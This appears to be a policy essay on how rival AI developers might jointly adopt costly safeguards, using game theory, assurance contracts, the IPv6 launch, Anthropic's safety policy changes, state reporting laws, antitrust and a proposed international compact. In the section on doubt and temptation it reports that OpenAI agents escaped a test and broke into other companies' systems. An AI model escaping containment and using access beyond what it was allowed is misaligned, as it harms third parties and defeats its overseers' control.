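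CSET's plan for tracking chips raises a similar conflict of interest, so it recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the checking system. Illinois could likewise license AI auditors and withdraw the licences of careless ones, much as browser makers stop trusting certificate authorities that misbehave. Licensing would exclude the worst auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient remaining one. If the state assigned an auditor to each developer and collected the fee itself, auditors would have no reason to please the companies they examine.

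Strict rules for auditors could leave too few of them at the start. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only about a year and a half remains to build the necessary expertise. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them presumably work for the developers, or used to. So Illinois might have to accept some imperfect auditors in 2028 and raise its requirements as more become available.

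A second party could repeat part of an audit with fewer experts than a full second audit would need. Public logs let Google check Symantec's account of its improperly issued certificates. AI auditors could similarly keep their test results and supporting evidence so that a regulator could recheck a random sample. An auditor that expects such a check has a reason not to be lenient, even if the developer is paying.

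## Can rival AI developers take on costly safeguards together?

Delaying a powerful model until its safeguards are ready costs a developer far more than an audit would, and the developer may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. Whether an agreement to wait can solve this problem depends on why each developer is reluctant to join. A developer may doubt that the others will join, or it may expect to profit by staying out while they do.

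### Doubt and temptation

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard. The table shows what one of them gets, in arbitrary units, in two versions of this choice.

| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 4 | 4 |
| It adopts alone | 0 | 0 |
| It abstains and its rival adopts | 2 | 5 |
| Neither adopts | 2 | 2 |

The names come from game theory. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone catches nothing and would have done better hunting hares. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray.

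In the stag hunt, the developer's only risk is bearing the cost alone. If it thinks its rival will adopt with probability p, adopting is worth 4p on average and abstaining is worth 2, so it adopts when p is above 1/2. If a sponsor promises to pay 1 to a developer that adopts alone, and nothing if both adopt, adopting is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average, so the developer adopts when p is above 1/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by abstaining, whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival adopts with probability p, abstaining is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from adopting. Even a developer that is certain its rival will adopt gets 5 by abstaining and 4 by adopting. Paying 1 to a developer that adopts alone changes nothing, and paying 3 would persuade one developer to adopt while the other abstained and collected 5. A penalty for abstaining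 works better. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer adopts if p is above 1/2, and with a penalty above 2, it adopts whatever it expects its rival to do.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the second game to AI, which seems right for a delay that lets competitors take the lead. But the game also depends on how dangerous a developer thinks its own models are. Expecting to lose 1.5 from accidents and lawsuits if its model is unsafe has the same effect on a developer as a penalty of 1.5. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced OpenAI to pause model training, so an alarming enough incident can make a company stop without an agreement.

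### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment binds a company only if enough named others adopt the measure too. Suppose the two developers can sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign. If either refuses, neither adopts and each gets 2. If both sign, each gets 4. A developer can't end up adopting alone by signing, and it can't get 5 by refusing. The contract can therefore get both to adopt even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the penalty for breaking it is more than 1, since a developer that breaks it gets 5 instead of 4.

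A developer may still not bother to sign if it expects the other to refuse. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to make signing worthwhile whether or not the other signs. In an ordinary assurance contract, such as a crowdfunding campaign, people get their money back if too few contribute. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract also pays them a bonus.

Tabarrok's example, which Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes, has ten people who each value a public good at $100. It costs $800, so each would gain $20 if all ten paid $80. Suppose the organiser needs all ten and offers a bonus of $5 to everyone who signs if the project fails:

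- If the other nine sign, the tenth person gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing, because the project fails without them.
- If anybody else refuses, a person gains $5 by signing and nothing by refusing.

Signing is better in both cases, so all ten should sign and the organiser should never have to pay the bonus. The organiser could charge $85 each and keep $50 for taking the risk. Tabarrok (1998) proved in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* that contributing is the best choice in his model whatever the others do. In a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, these contracts increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017).

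With a bonus of 0.5, a developer in the earlier example would get 4 by signing if all the others sign, 2.5 by signing if any of them refuses, and 2 by refusing. But the organiser has to know what the safeguard is worth to each developer. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some minimum. If one of ten developers would lose from the safeguard, it will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other nine their bonuses and have no agreement. Developers that expect this may sign just for the bonus. Requiring only nine signatures doesn't solve the problem, because each developer would then hope to be the one left out. An organiser could at least interview the few leading AI developers first, which would be impossible with a large public.

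### A switch that competitors made together

The Internet Society got rival companies to turn on IPv6 together, so that none risked losing customers by going first. It began with a one-day trial on 8 June 2011. The companies planned to switch back at the end of the day, so none would have to keep IPv6 on if it caused trouble. The Internet Society's *World IPv6 Launch Solidifies Global Support for New Internet Protocol* (2012) then announced a permanent switch by 6 June 2012.

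More than 3,000 web companies, 60 internet providers and five makers of home network equipment took part in the IPv6 launch, according to THE Journal's *IPv6 Now Enabled by Default on Thousands of Web sites* (2012). They included direct competitors such as Google and Yahoo!, and Comcast and AT&T. Thaler attributes the launch's success largely to the Internet Society, which did not compete with any of them for customers.

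The launch was probably closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. A website that stayed out might have gained a few frustrated visitors from its rivals, but hardly enough to justify falling behind on a change everyone expected to make eventually. Outsiders could also check whether a site had switched. AI developers that agreed to delay their best models would give up much more, and outsiders would find it much harder to check whether they had complied. The launch is therefore a good precedent for switching on a common safeguard but a weak one for a joint pause. A trial period could still help with a pause, because companies are more likely to try something they can reverse.

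### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

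Anthropic hoped this would start a "race to the top" in which other companies copied its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that February.

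This was fast, but publishing a framework costs little, and each company writes its own limits. The expensive part comes later, when a model reaches those limits, and there is less evidence from that stage. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, which include software that blocks requests related to chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost and that some other companies introduced similar filters. So a safeguard with a moderate cost can spread among rivals, at least if it doesn't delay their models.

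### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't. It gave three reasons. First, government action on AI safety had been slow. Second, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report it cited, the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible". Third, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.

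Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

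The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also contained three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
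| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

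In principle, a conditional promise is better suited to a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that will adopt only alongside its rival gives the rival a reason to join, whereas the rival of a developer that promises to adopt unconditionally can abstain and collect the payoff of 5. But Anthropic's version leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to do so. If every developer promised to match the others once they had strong safeguards, all of them could keep that promise by doing nothing. A contract that binds everyone once the last company signs avoids this problem.

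The critics' point about trust is harder to answer. Other developers will join only if they believe the promise, and they are less likely to believe a company that has already withdrawn a commitment.

### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The statement doesn't bind Anthropic, but competitors can see from it what they would get in return for joining.

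The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They stated that no company was in a position to slow down alone.

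A petition can achieve little by itself. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. The signatories of the 2026 petition are better placed and ask for a mechanism that would address this problem, but their signatures still don't commit their companies to anything.

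Anthropic then took a smaller step alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

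The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If the wait stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

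Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little for everyone else, as happens when a developer adopts a safeguard alone. The delay could matter more if it makes competitors expect Anthropic to keep a joint agreement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails by that evening, but a developer gives up much less by calling for rules than by delaying a model.

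Amodei also describes a recruiting benefit for companies that move first. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Recruitment is probably a good way to spread inexpensive practices that researchers value, but it seems unlikely to make up for months of lost sales.

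### Sharing news of incidents

A developer that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can fix the same flaw before anyone exploits it. But a company that reports a failure risks embarrassment and lawsuits, and it could instead read other companies' reports without publishing its own. A members-only arrangement can address this by giving reports only to companies that agree to share theirs.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from outsiders, and new capabilities that cause concern. The agreement is voluntary, and members can't easily tell whether one of them is withholding information about an incident.

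Two state laws require some reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

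The reports go to the state, so a competitor with the same flaw may not hear about it in time. California will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, once a year starting in 2027. The forum's agreement could remain the faster way to warn other developers. The laws could make the agreement more reliable, because a company that must report an incident to the state anyway has less reason to hide it from the other members.

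### Does the law remove the penalty for going first?

State laws remove the disadvantage of publishing a framework or reporting an incident, because large competitors have to do it too, but they do much less to remove the disadvantage of adopting costly safeguards. Under SB 53, each developer still decides what its framework requires, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a developer with strict limits can still lose business to one with looser limits.

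The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, probably less than a leading developer could earn by releasing a major model a few weeks earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty doesn't change anyone's choice if it is smaller than the gain from abstaining.

Amodei wants federal law to go further, with compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block training or release if a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. He also suggests that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. A law like this could place the same burden on all competing American developers. Lifland supports the testing and expects the waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming it applies to every small improvement from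 January 2027.

A national law would not bind developers in other countries. In September 2026 a US Treasury official rejected a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Governments then face the same prisoner's dilemma, with no authority above them that can impose a fine.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law may forbid the kinds of agreement that would work best. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like such an agreement. World IPv6 Launch didn't raise this problem, because the companies were adding a service rather than withholding one.

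Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but none can rely on the others to do the same. If they sign a formal agreement, the risk is much higher. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

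A court may not accept the argument that the pause protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation, especially since a losing defendant can owe three times the damage.

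AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in September that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

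The critics have good reason to be suspicious. An agreement among today's leaders to release fewer models could keep their prices high as well as protect the public, and a broad antitrust exemption would make it hard to tell which they intended. Companies may not need an exemption for most safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information. That would help companies respond to incidents, but it wouldn't help them agree to a pause.

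For a pause, Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. The law would also provide the penalty needed to resolve the prisoner's dilemma. He considers this the least likely option in the near term, and suggests that regulators meanwhile publish guidance on which joint safety measures they would accept.

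### Checking that rivals have stopped

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody is likely to notice the cheating. In the earlier example, a developer gains 1 by breaking the agreement. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than 4 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Training happens in private data centres, and the audits and chip checks that could reveal it are at an early stage. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. They could see unreleased models, which an auditor who visits once a year might miss. Competitors might accept this more readily than inspections by one another, since evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped training without passing on its methods.

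Inspectors would also need to know when a pause should begin, and even the company that built a model can be unsure. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Developers with billions of dollars at stake would have strong reason to dispute a threshold that depends on this kind of evidence. A fixed waiting period would leave less to dispute, because inspectors would mainly have to check dates and how the company was using the model.

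### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement that could address the rivalry between countries. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four aims:

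1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The British government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it means Britain is asking others to commit to rules it hasn't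 yet adopted.

The aims on reporting and independent checks would help countries to trust one another. The announcement doesn't mention penalties or what would make developers slow down. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help with testing models. If Britain reserved some of that help for countries that sign, those without a testing institute would have a reason to join early, even if few others had.

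This would do little to attract the United States or China, which have the most to lose by slowing down alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both to join. Without them, the compact would cover few of the companies that build the most capable models.
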